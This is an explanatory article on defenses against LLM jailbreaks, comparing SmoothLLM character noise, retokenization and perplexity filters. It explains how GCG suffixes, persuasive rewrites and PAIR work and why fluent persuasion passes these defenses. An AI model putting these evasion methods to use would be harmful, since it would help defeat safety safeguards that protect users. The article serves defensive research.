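# Why character-level perturbation defenses fail against semantic persuasion attacks

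## Gibberish suffixes, persuasive rewrites and the defenses between user and model

Character-level perturbation protects large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, against messages designed to get past their safety rules. Before the model answers, a separate program randomly inserts or replaces characters in the user's message. This defeats most attacks that attach machine-made gibberish to a harmful request, but it is much less effective against attacks that put the request into fluent prose and argue for it. Two related defenses also work on the text of a message without interpreting it. One changes how the text is split into units before the model processes it, and the other measures how improbable the text is.

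### Tokens, safety training and refusal

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first divides the text into these tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and gives the model each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The same characters can be divided in more than one way. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) give the example of "studying", which can reach the model as one token or as "study" followed by "ing".

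Given a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model computes $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$, the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It produces a reply by choosing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The first few words of a reply therefore affect everything after them.

Models first learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the internet, which include a good deal of dangerous and abusive material. Developers then add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) name the usual methods in *Guarding the Guardrails*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization often follows, and both push the model towards the answers that people prefer when they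 compare several. All of these methods adjust probabilities so that the model is likely to refuse a request for help with a burglary, but they do not reliably delete what it knows about burglary. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

### How researchers count a success

The standard measure of a jailbreaking method is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Let $R_j$ be the model's reply to the attack on request $j$, and let a judge $J$ assign 1 to a harmful reply and 0 to any other. Over $n$ requests,

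$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}J(R_j).$$

The requests usually come from a published list. One of the most common is AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that Zou, Wang and colleagues compiled in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They count an attack as successful when the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction.

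The judge that decides whether a reply counts as a reasonable attempt can be a person, a purpose-built classifier, a general chat model with grading instructions, or a simple search for stock refusal phrases. With a phrase search, any reply that lacks a phrase such as "I'm sorry" counts as a success. This method is easy to run, but it causes problems in studies that add noise to prompts. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, found that a model given a heavily scrambled prompt often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several commonly used judges score that harmless reply as a jailbreak.

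More elaborate judges also make mistakes. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time; it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies and missed 7% of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard in their experiments because they wanted few false alarms, so the attack success rates they report are probably too low.

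Later tests found wider gaps. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 model answers that people had already labelled. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, while a dedicated classifier caught 97% but raised more false alarms. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the ASR of one optimized-suffix attack on a single target model ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which language model did the judging. That range overstates the effect of scoring alone, because the judge also guided the attack as it ran and each figure comes from a separate run. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports highly consistent rates from GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B, though two judges can agree with each other and both differ from what a person would decide.

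The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the number of attempts. When Zou and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 with a single suffix, they succeeded on 47.4% of requests. The figure rose to 86.6% when they counted a request as a success if any suffix from a small set worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens careless comparisons of ASR to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. For instance, Zou and colleagues report 99% success for their suffix method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open chat model. Chao and colleagues report 56% for the same method on the 13-billion-parameter version, but they used a different list of requests and a stricter judge. Both figures are correct, but these differences mean the gap cannot be attributed to model size.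 An ASR is most informative when compared with another from the same experiment, one measured with a defense and the other without it.

### What each attack changes

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the suffix method of Zou and colleagues, leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a string of tokens after it. The method searches for a string that makes the model most likely to open its reply with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is", followed by the content of the request, because a model that begins this way tends to continue. The search starts from a meaningless string and repeatedly replaces single tokens. It narrows down which replacements to test using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the probability of the desired opening.

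This search does not reward readable text, so it usually produces a jumble of word fragments, code symbols and punctuation that no person would write and that gives no reason to comply. It requires access to a model's internal parameters and, by default, about 256,000 queries per suffix. Suffixes found on small open models can also work on commercial ones, but very unevenly. In 2023 they worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 and about 2% of requests to Claude 2.

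A persuasive rewrite keeps the aim of a request but replaces its text. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) named the result a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP) in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew on psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing to group 40 persuasion techniques under 13 strategies. The techniques include logical appeal, expert endorsement, storytelling, threats and misrepresentation. They then trained a language model to reword a given request with a given technique. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. That standard is strict for a single answer, but in the main experiment the attack on a request counted as a failure only after ten passes through all 40 techniques, or up to 400 rewrites.

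The rewriting uses no gradients, and someone with no technical training could do it by hand, which is why Zeng and colleagues studied it. Giarrusso and colleagues, who list persuasion as one of seven families of jailbreak, suggest that it might work because models learn patterns of influence and negotiation from the large amounts of human dialogue in their training data. This is plausible, but they offer it as background to a classification rather than as an experimental finding.

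Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the method of Chao and colleagues, falls between GCG and persuasive rewriting because it searches automatically, as GCG does, but through fluent text. One language model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the first model receives the prompt, answer and score and tries again. Against Vicuna, each success took ten queries on average. Chao and colleagues use three sets of starting instructions for the attacking model, based on logical appeal, authority endorsement and role-playing. The first two are also techniques in Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy, so PAIR is partly a persuasion attack. Zeng and colleagues nonetheless class it separately because its prompts often rely on an invented scene or persona. A defense that holds up against PAIR has therefore been tested against fluent attacks,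 but not specifically against persuasive ones.

### Three surface defenses and one sentence about smoking

SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues' version of randomized smoothing for prompts, makes several copies of a message and changes a set percentage of the characters in each. It then uses a vote over the model's replies to these copies to decide which kind of reply the user gets.

Retokenization changes the token boundaries but not the characters. The tokenizer randomly skips some of the merges that normally join fragments into words, so the model receives more and smaller tokens.

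A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt's tokens are, on average, given the tokens before them. It flags prompts that score above a threshold, without altering them. Gibberish tends to score above the threshold, while fluent prose does not.

The table uses a harmless request to show what these operations do to an argument. Zeng and colleagues illustrate logical appeal with the request "Please quit smoking." Their persuasive version opens with a sentence about disease, then describes the minutes of life lost to each cigarette and the benefits of stopping now. The first row gives the plain request, and the next three give forms of that opening sentence. In the third row, 8 of the sentence's 82 characters are replaced. In the fourth, slashes that are not part of the text mark places where a tokenizer might split a word.

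| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Please quit smoking. |
| Persuasive | Smoking increases your risk of lung cancer, heart disease, and respiratory issues. |
| Persuasive, 10% of characters swapped | Smo7ing incrqases yo%r risk of lung cwncer, heaKt di4ease, and respi&atory issbes. |
| Persuasive, retokenized | Smok/ing incre/ases your ri/sk of lu/ng can/cer, he/art dis/ease, and resp/irat/ory iss/ues. |

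The swapped version is ugly but readable, and its case against smoking is as strong as before. The retokenized version would look normal on a screen. A perplexity filter doesn't change the text, so it would not add a fifth row, and it would be unlikely to flag the fluent sentence in the second. Whether a language model recovers the argument as easily as a person does has to be tested, and the answer may differ between models.

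Character noise turns an optimized suffix from one jumble into another. A person would see no loss, but Robey and colleagues found that the attack then usually fails. Zeng and colleagues found that character noise stopped few of their persuasive prompts, which suggests that the two attacks depend on different properties of the prompt.

The suffix probably depends on an exact string, while a persuasive rewrite could work through either or both of two changes. It gives reasons for complying, and it rewords the request, perhaps into something that safety training did not teach the model to refuse. Rewording can matter a great deal without any persuasion. When some of Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the team spent at most 30 seconds on each request rephrasing the readable part, and nearly all of the requests then went through. Both the reasons and the new wording survive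 a few swapped letters, so if character noise fails to stop a persuasive prompt, that doesn't by itself show that the model was persuaded.

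## SmoothLLM: random character changes and a vote

An optimized suffix that works only as an exact string should fail once a few of its characters change. A defender does not have to find the suffix first, because random errors scattered over the whole prompt will hit it anyway. Robey and colleagues took this idea from randomized smoothing, a method that protects image classifiers against attackers who alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies each noisy version and returns the most common label. If $f$ is the original classifier, $x$ the picture and $x'$ a noisy version of it, the smoothed classifier is

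$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\left[f(x')=c\right],$$

where $c$ runs over the possible labels. A slight change to the picture barely shifts these probabilities. When one label has a clear lead, researchers can therefore prove that no change below a certain size will overturn it.

SmoothLLM keeps the noise and the vote, but this proof does not apply to it. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model writes text of any length, and two harmless replies to the same question may share few words. Robey and colleagues therefore vote on whether each reply is a jailbreak. Their guarantee also depends on an assumption about how character changes stop adversarial suffixes from working, which only experiments can check.

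### The algorithm

SmoothLLM handles every prompt in five steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, typically no more than 20.
2. It changes $q$ percent of the characters in each copy, choosing them afresh each time.
3. It sends each altered copy to the model and collects the replies $R_1,\dots,R_N$.
4. A judge $J$ scores each reply 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.
5. It takes a vote on the scores and returns a randomly chosen reply from the winning side.

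The result of the vote is

$$V=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J(R_j)>\gamma\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is normally one half, so a tie counts as harmless.

Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of change. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen character. A swap replaces each chosen character with a random one, as in the smoking example above. A patch replaces a block of consecutive characters. The new characters come from an alphabet of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces. All three kinds of change can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the program has no information about where a suffix begins or whether there is one.

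In the fifth step, if the judge marks six of ten replies as jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of those six to the user. An operator with a reliable judge could instead withhold any reply that it flags. In the GCG experiments, however, the judge only searched for stock refusal phrases, so the vote measured whether the model tended to refuse.

### How likely the vote is to succeed

To calculate how often the defense should work, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix has a sharp breaking point. Let $G$ be the harmful request and $S$ the suffix that follows it. The suffix is k-unstable if it stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change:

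$$J\big(\mathrm{LLM}([G;S'])\big)=0\iff d_H(S,S')\ge k.$$

Here $S'$ is an altered suffix of the same length, $[G;S']$ is the request with that suffix attached, and $\mathrm{LLM}(\cdot)$ is the model's reply. The Hamming distance $d_H(S,S')$ counts the positions where the two suffixes differ. If $k=5$, for example, four changes never stop the attack and five always do. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six jailbreak defenses, describes the condition more loosely, as one in which at most $k$ character changes destroy the attack's effect.

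The defense success probability (DSP) is the chance that SmoothLLM returns a reply that the judge scores as harmless. For swaps and a simple majority vote it is

$$\mathrm{DSP}=\sum_{h\ge N/2}\binom{N}{h}\alpha^{h}(1-\alpha)^{N-h}.$$

In this sum, $\alpha$ is the chance that a single altered copy gets a harmless reply, $h$ is the number of copies that do, which runs from half of $N$ to $N$, and $\binom{N}{h}$ is the number of ways to choose $h$ copies out of $N$. The sum is calculated in the same way as the chance of getting at least five heads in ten tosses of a biased coin.

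If the suffix is k-unstable, then

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{M}P_i\,Q_i,$$

where

$$P_i=\binom{s}{i}\binom{r}{M-i}\Big/\binom{r+s}{M},\qquad Q_i=\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}(1-u)^{\ell}u^{i-\ell}.$$

The request has $r$ characters and the suffix has $s$. SmoothLLM picks $M$ positions, where $M$ is the fraction $q$ of the whole prompt's length, rounded down. $P_i$ is the probability that exactly $i$ of these positions fall inside the suffix. $Q_i$ is the probability that at least $k$ of those $i$ characters actually change, and $\ell$ counts the ones that do. A random replacement matches the original character with probability $u=1/v$, where $v$ is the number of characters in the alphabet. Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ where this version has $\binom{s}{i}$, which must be a misprint because the probabilities would then add up to almost zero.

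For Llama 2, Meta's open chat model, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, and the suffix took up 95 of them. At $q=10\%$, SmoothLLM picks 16 positions, and about nine of them land in the suffix. The table gives the formula's results for these averages, with $v=100$ and ten copies.

| Changes needed to break the suffix ($k$) | Chance that one copy is enough ($\alpha$) | Chance that a ten-copy vote succeeds (DSP) |
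|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 17 or more | 0 | 0 |

A suffix that breaks after five changes almost never survives even one noisy copy, but one that needs 17 always survives because SmoothLLM changes at most 16 characters. The formal guarantee does not cover the second case because it requires $k$, the number of changes needed to break the suffix, to be no larger than $M$, the number of characters SmoothLLM changes.

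The vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If each copy has a 0.8 chance of getting a harmless reply, a vote over ten copies raises that chance to about 0.99. But if the chance per copy is only 0.2, the vote lowers it to about 0.03, and a single noisy copy would protect the user better. More copies therefore help only against attacks that noise already stops about half the time or more.

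A higher $q$ would break suffixes that survive a lower one, but it would also damage ordinary prompts. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that heavy character noise often makes a prompt incoherent before it yields a useful guarantee, and proposes removing whole tokens instead.

### Why the guarantee does not cover persuasion

The formula requires a prompt that divides into a request and a suffix. Breaking the suffix is enough because it leaves a plain harmful request with some typing errors, which safety training has taught the model to refuse. In a persuasive rewrite, the argument and the request are the same text, so character changes can't break the argument and leave a plain request for the model to refuse.

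One could treat the entire rewrite as the suffix, so that every change lands in it. SmoothLLM would still work only if the rewrite had a breaking point of 16 changes or fewer in a prompt of 168 characters, and nothing about how the rewrite works suggests that it does. The smoking sentence above lost 8 of its 82 characters and kept its whole argument. Enough noise would make any argument unreadable, but it would do the same to a harmless question of the same length.

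Without a known breaking point, the formula can't be used to calculate $\alpha$, and the only way to find it is to send noisy copies to the model and count the harmless replies. The formula for the vote still applies, so if the model complies with most noisy copies of a persuasive prompt, voting makes a harmful answer almost certain. SmoothLLM might still stop some of these prompts, since noise might affect a model in ways that it would not affect a person, but the mathematics can't guarantee this in advance.

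### Results against optimized suffixes

Robey and colleagues used GCG to generate adversarial suffixes for the AdvBench requests against Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, then tested the resulting prompts on SmoothLLM in five trials. Without a defense, the suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. When SmoothLLM randomly swapped characters in more than six copies of each prompt, both rates fell below 1%. The defense also reduced the success rates of two other automated attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to close to zero.

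Suffixes found on Vicuna worked on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, and SmoothLLM reduced this to below 1%. But for the commercial models, Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of $N$ and $q$ and reported the best one. An operator who has to choose the settings in advance might do slightly worse.

It is less clear how much of the protection comes from the noise and how much from the vote. Robey and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that changing 10% of a suffix's characters by insertion or patch brings GCG's success rate below 1%, but in the caption to the supporting chart they attribute the result to swaps. On the DebugML blog, they say more modestly that the chart shows insertions and swaps cutting the success rate by an order of magnitude.

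Other results in the paper cast doubt on both versions of the stronger claim. With only two copies and $q=10\%$, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Model | No defense | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

A tie counts as harmless, so an attack gets past two copies only if both produce a jailbreak. It must therefore get past a single copy at least as often. On these figures, GCG still succeeds at least 13.9% of the time on Vicuna after one round of swaps, far above 1%. Suffixes are fragile, but much of the protection on Vicuna comes from the extra copies.

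Some of the remaining attack successes are probably false positives. With four copies or fewer, SmoothLLM sometimes did worse at $q=20\%$ than at lower settings. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which counts incoherent replies to scrambled prompts as jailbreaks. They call the point at which this starts the incoherency threshold.

Robey and colleagues also tested whether GCG could adapt to the defense. GCG needs gradients, which it cannot calculate through random character changes and a vote, so they built an approximation of SmoothLLM that adds noise to tokens, ran GCG on that, and tried the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These were no stronger than ordinary suffixes. The test is useful but narrow, because it covers only one way of adapting a gradient-based search, and an attacker who writes fluent prose can try another wording without using gradients.

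### Results against PAIR

SmoothLLM's main test against fluent text is PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. Robey and colleagues ran this test on JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, with SmoothLLM fixed at ten copies and $q=5\%$. They also tested a perplexity filter, which blocked any prompt less probable than the least probable plain request in the benchmark.

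| Model attacked with PAIR | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

In the same comparison, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5. It stopped only about half of PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4. The Llama 2 figures are too low to be informative.

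GPT-3.5 is an exception. Robey and colleagues report in their main results that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success on it by a factor of 29. That figure appears to come from the best of many combinations of settings, and the factor is about six in the comparison with fixed settings. Even so, noise stopped far more of the fluent attacks on GPT-3.5 than on Vicuna or GPT-4, so character noise can sometimes defeat prompts written by a language model.

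One possible clue is that the perplexity filter was almost as effective as SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5 but did very little on Vicuna or GPT-4. The PAIR prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 must therefore have included a lot of unusual text, which may also be easier to disrupt with character changes. Robey and colleagues do not investigate this, and GPT-3.5 may instead have been more likely to refuse misspelled prompts.

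The overall rate of 47% for Vicuna probably means that noise stops some PAIR prompts and barely affects others, rather than half-weakening them all, because ten votes push each prompt strongly towards one outcome. Robey (2024) observes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that PAIR's three sets of starting instructions can lead to very different jailbreaks. The SmoothLLM results do not separate these sets, so they do not show whether prompts based on logical appeal or authority withstand noise better than those based on role-playing.

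These figures may also overstate how well the defense works. JBB-Behaviors supplies ready-made attack prompts along with the requests, so PAIR probably did not revise its prompts against the noisy system. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Robey and colleagues claim only that SmoothLLM improves robustness to these attacks, whereas in the 2024 version they claimed the best results to date.

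### The cost to ordinary users

On DebugML, Robey and colleagues call SmoothLLM "a cheap defense for an expensive attack." This is fair for GCG, which takes at least 90 minutes to produce a suffix on a powerful graphics processor, while SmoothLLM needs about four seconds. The comparison is different for PAIR, which averages ten queries per success on Vicuna. With ten copies, SmoothLLM makes the operator run that many queries for every message, including harmless ones.

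The noise also makes answers worse. PIQA is a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, so guessing gives 50%. With patches at $q=5\%$ and 20 copies, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps protect better against GCG but lowered the scores further, to 64.3% and 66.1% with the same settings. With only two copies, Llama 2 scored 55.1%, not far above guessing.

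Robey and colleagues' results on two other tests do not support their description of the losses as particularly small. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options, swaps at $q=5\%$ took Llama 2 from 33.8% to below the 25% that guessing would give. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a statement is toxic, the scores hardly moved, but the undefended models had little accuracy to lose because they were already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

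Many everyday requests are open-ended, and the best evidence of how SmoothLLM affects them is a test of whether the model follows detailed instructions. Performance on this test fell steadily as $q$ rose, and Robey and colleagues consider the loss manageable only when $q$ is at most about 5%. They suggest that paraphrasing a prompt might do less damage than misspelling it. Robey and his three colleagues later helped Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) develop that approach in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*.

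The SmoothLLM paper also proposes a variant that avoids the loss by using the noisy copies only for the vote and answering the original prompt if the vote comes out harmless. As described, this cannot work, because when noise breaks a GCG suffix, the vote comes out harmless and the model then receives the original prompt with the suffix intact. Yet the paper reports success rates of 2% or less for GCG against this variant, so the rule tested was probably different from the one described.

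### A guarantee that allows for exceptions

The assumption of a sharp breaking point turns out to be wrong even for GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, generated attacks for 500 harmful requests, changed increasing numbers of characters and measured how often the attacks still worked on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success fell quickly with the first few changes and then levelled off above zero. They describe the curves with the formula

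$$\mathrm{ASR}(i)\approx ae^{-bi}+c,$$

where $i$ is the number of changed characters, $a$ sets the size of the initial drop, $b$ its speed, and $c$ the success rate that remains however many characters change.

Their explanation is that an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change has probability $p$ of hitting one, the chance of missing them all after $i$ changes is $(1-p)^i$, which falls exponentially. For GCG and swaps on Llama 2, they estimate $a=0.292$, $b=0.376$ and $c=0.013$. If the explanation is right, $b$ implies that each swap has about a 31% chance of breaking the suffix, and $c$ implies that about 1% of attacks still work however many characters are swapped.

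Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original assumption overly conservative. That is true below $k$, where it gives no credit for changes that break a suffix early. Above $k$ it is too optimistic, because it rules out successes that they observed. They therefore replace it with a weaker condition. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if, once at least $k$ of its characters have changed, it still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that one copy draws a harmless reply is then at least

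$$\alpha\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{M}P_i.$$

$P_i$ is again the probability that exactly $i$ of the chosen positions fall inside the suffix. The vote calculation stays the same. The bound ignores the small chance that a replacement character matches the original, so it is very slightly too high.

In the SmoothLLM paper's worked example, an organization wants a 95% chance of stopping a GCG attack on Llama 2 and accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so $k=6$. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and $q=10\%$, the paper recommends ten copies. By its formula, two would be enough, since $\alpha$ is at least 0.93 and a tie counts as harmless.

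However, the measurements don't fully support the guarantee, because the fitted curves average over many prompts while the vote concerns one prompt at a time. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every attack succeeds on 5% of its noisy copies, and the vote will then stop nearly all attacks. It could also mean that one attack in 20 succeeds on almost all of its noisy copies, and the vote will then let that attack through almost every time.

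Kumarappan and Mehrotra say their framework covers fluent attacks as well as suffixes, and they also measured PAIR, whose success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. They attribute this to "semantic resilience", meaning that the attack works through the meaning of the prompt, which a few wrong characters do not change. A defender would need a larger $k$, more copies or a higher $\varepsilon$ to get a guarantee against PAIR.

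The new condition formally extends to fluent attacks, but it guarantees very little for them. If the whole prompt counts as the suffix, every change lands in it, the sum in the bound equals 1, and the bound reduces to $\alpha\ge 1-\varepsilon$. This only restates how often noise stops the attack in experiments. If a persuasive prompt still works in 80% of its noisy copies, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.8, and the bound guarantees a harmless reply from only one copy in five. At that rate, a ten-copy vote stops the attack about 3% of the time.

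## The 2023 Maryland tests of perplexity filtering and retokenization

SmoothLLM damages a suffix without locating it. A defender could instead block prompts that contain gibberish, or keep all the characters and change only how the tokenizer groups them. Jain and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, tested both approaches in 2023 to see how well basic versions of the defenses developed for image classifiers would protect language models.

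### The models, the attack and the attacker's knowledge

Jain and colleagues ran GCG on two open chat models at once, Vicuna and Guanaco, each with 7 billion parameters. The search ran for 500 steps, required 513,000 model evaluations across the two models, and produced 20-token suffixes. They added the suffixes to AdvBench requests and sent the combined prompts to these two models and three others of similar size.

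Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna, 96% to Guanaco and 70% to Falcon, but only 12% to MPT and 4% to ChatGLM. When harmful requests had no suffix, Vicuna complied with about 6% of them, Guanaco with 31% and Falcon with 78%. The suffix therefore greatly increased compliance in Vicuna but did not increase it in Falcon, which seldom refused in the first place.

Jain and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker can inspect and run every part of the defense, while a gray-box attacker can't see key parts of it, such as the filter or the model's parameters. They consider the gray-box case more realistic, because someone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing and then doesn't need a jailbreak. They still tried a white-box attack on each defense.

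### How a perplexity filter works

To score a prompt, the filter takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability and averages the results. For a prompt $X$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(X)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and the prompt passes if this average is below a threshold $T$. Perplexity itself, $\mathrm{PPL}(X)$, is the exponential of the average. A perplexity of 30 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 30 equally likely tokens. In one place Jain and colleagues print the sum without dividing by $n$, but their filter does divide. Otherwise, almost any long prompt would exceed the threshold.

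With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token that scores 3.5 nats had a probability of about 3%, and one that scores 9 nats had a probability of about 1 in 8,100. Suppose a prompt contains 80 tokens of ordinary prose at 3.5 nats each, followed by a 20-token suffix at 9 nats each. Then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}=\frac{80\times 3.5+20\times 9}{100}=4.6,\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{4.6}\approx 99.$$

The prose alone has a perplexity of about 33 and the suffix alone about 8,100, but the average over the whole prompt is only 99. A filter with a threshold of 150 would let the prompt through, and an attacker could lower the average further by adding more prose.

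A windowed filter avoids this dilution by dividing the prompt into short runs of tokens, called windows, and measuring the perplexity of each. It flags the prompt if any window's perplexity is too high. In the example, a window within the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100, however much prose comes before it.

Jain and colleagues used windows of ten tokens and used each model to compute perplexity for its own filter. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request or, for the windowed filter, of any window in those requests. By design, the filter never flags a plain harmful request from the list. It flags only text with higher perplexity and leaves the model to refuse other harmful requests.

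### Results on gibberish and on ordinary prompts

The basic filter caught all the attacked prompts on four of the five models and 99% of them on ChatGLM. The windowed version caught them all. The basic filter probably did so well because AdvBench requests are short, so a 20-token suffix makes up a large part of the prompt and greatly raises its perplexity.

To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. The basic filter flagged 6.3% of these on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. On Vicuna the rates were 11% and 15%, while on Falcon both were below 4%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that blocking as many as one in ten legitimate prompts would be unacceptable in a public service. They suggest that an operator could instead pass flagged prompts to a second defense or use the flags to help identify malicious users.

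A white-box attacker would try to find a suffix that reads more naturally. Jain and colleagues therefore added low perplexity as a second goal to the GCG search and varied its weight. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all of the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. The attack also became much weaker. Suffixes of 20 tokens succeeded on 32% of requests at this weight, and higher weights made them useless.

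Shorter suffixes did somewhat better. Ten-token suffixes succeeded on 52% of requests, and 32% of these suffixes passed the windowed filter. If passing the filter and jailbreaking the model were independent, about 17% of the prompts would have done both, and the true figure cannot be above 32%. The search had trouble finding text that was both effective and fairly natural.

This applies more to GCG than to suffixes in general. Jain and colleagues warned that text optimizers might improve quickly, and several later methods do produce readable attacks. By 2025, the revised version of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) described low perplexity as a de facto requirement for new attacks, because perplexity filters had become so well established. These filters still stop the original GCG, but attackers now have less reason to use that attack.

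### Perplexity and prompt length

Choosing a threshold is harder with a realistic mixture of prompts. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) compared 1,407 GCG prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones, including questions, instructions, conversations and searches for computer code. They measured the perplexity of each prompt with GPT-2, a small and much older language model. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the genuine attacks were above 200.

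Some ordinary prompts had perplexity scores ten times higher than those of the attacks. These were mostly single words and short phrases, especially ones that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A short prompt gives the model little context for predicting each token, and it has few other tokens to bring the average down.

GCG prompts, by contrast, are fairly long because of the suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They scored it with the F2 measure, which penalizes missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. The classifier reached 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000.

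In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks but missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas had only 79 handwritten jailbreaks in total, so the classifier had few to train on. More examples might not have helped much, because these prompts lie among the ordinary ones on a chart of perplexity against length.

Neither number depends much on what a prompt means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with three short sentences, also measured with GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad", which means the opposite, has a perplexity of 237. Adding one letter to make "This film is goodd" keeps the meaning but raises the perplexity to 1,045, above the 1,000 threshold.

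Meaningless text can also have very low perplexity if it is repetitive. Some of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas generated still ended in GCG's starting string, a row of 20 exclamation marks, and scored below 18.

### Why persuasive text passes

Persuasive rewrites are fluent, so a perplexity filter has nothing unusual to detect. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) had a language model rewrite the AdvBench requests using psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, which include authority, scarcity and social proof. They used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of these prompts with that of other attacks.

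| Type of prompt | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|
| Persuasive rewrites based on Cialdini's principles | 23.62 |
| PAPs that use logical appeal | 26.67 |
| PAIR prompts | 45.10 |
| Plain requests with a short affirmative phrase added | 52.50 |
| GCG prompts | 15,895.51 |

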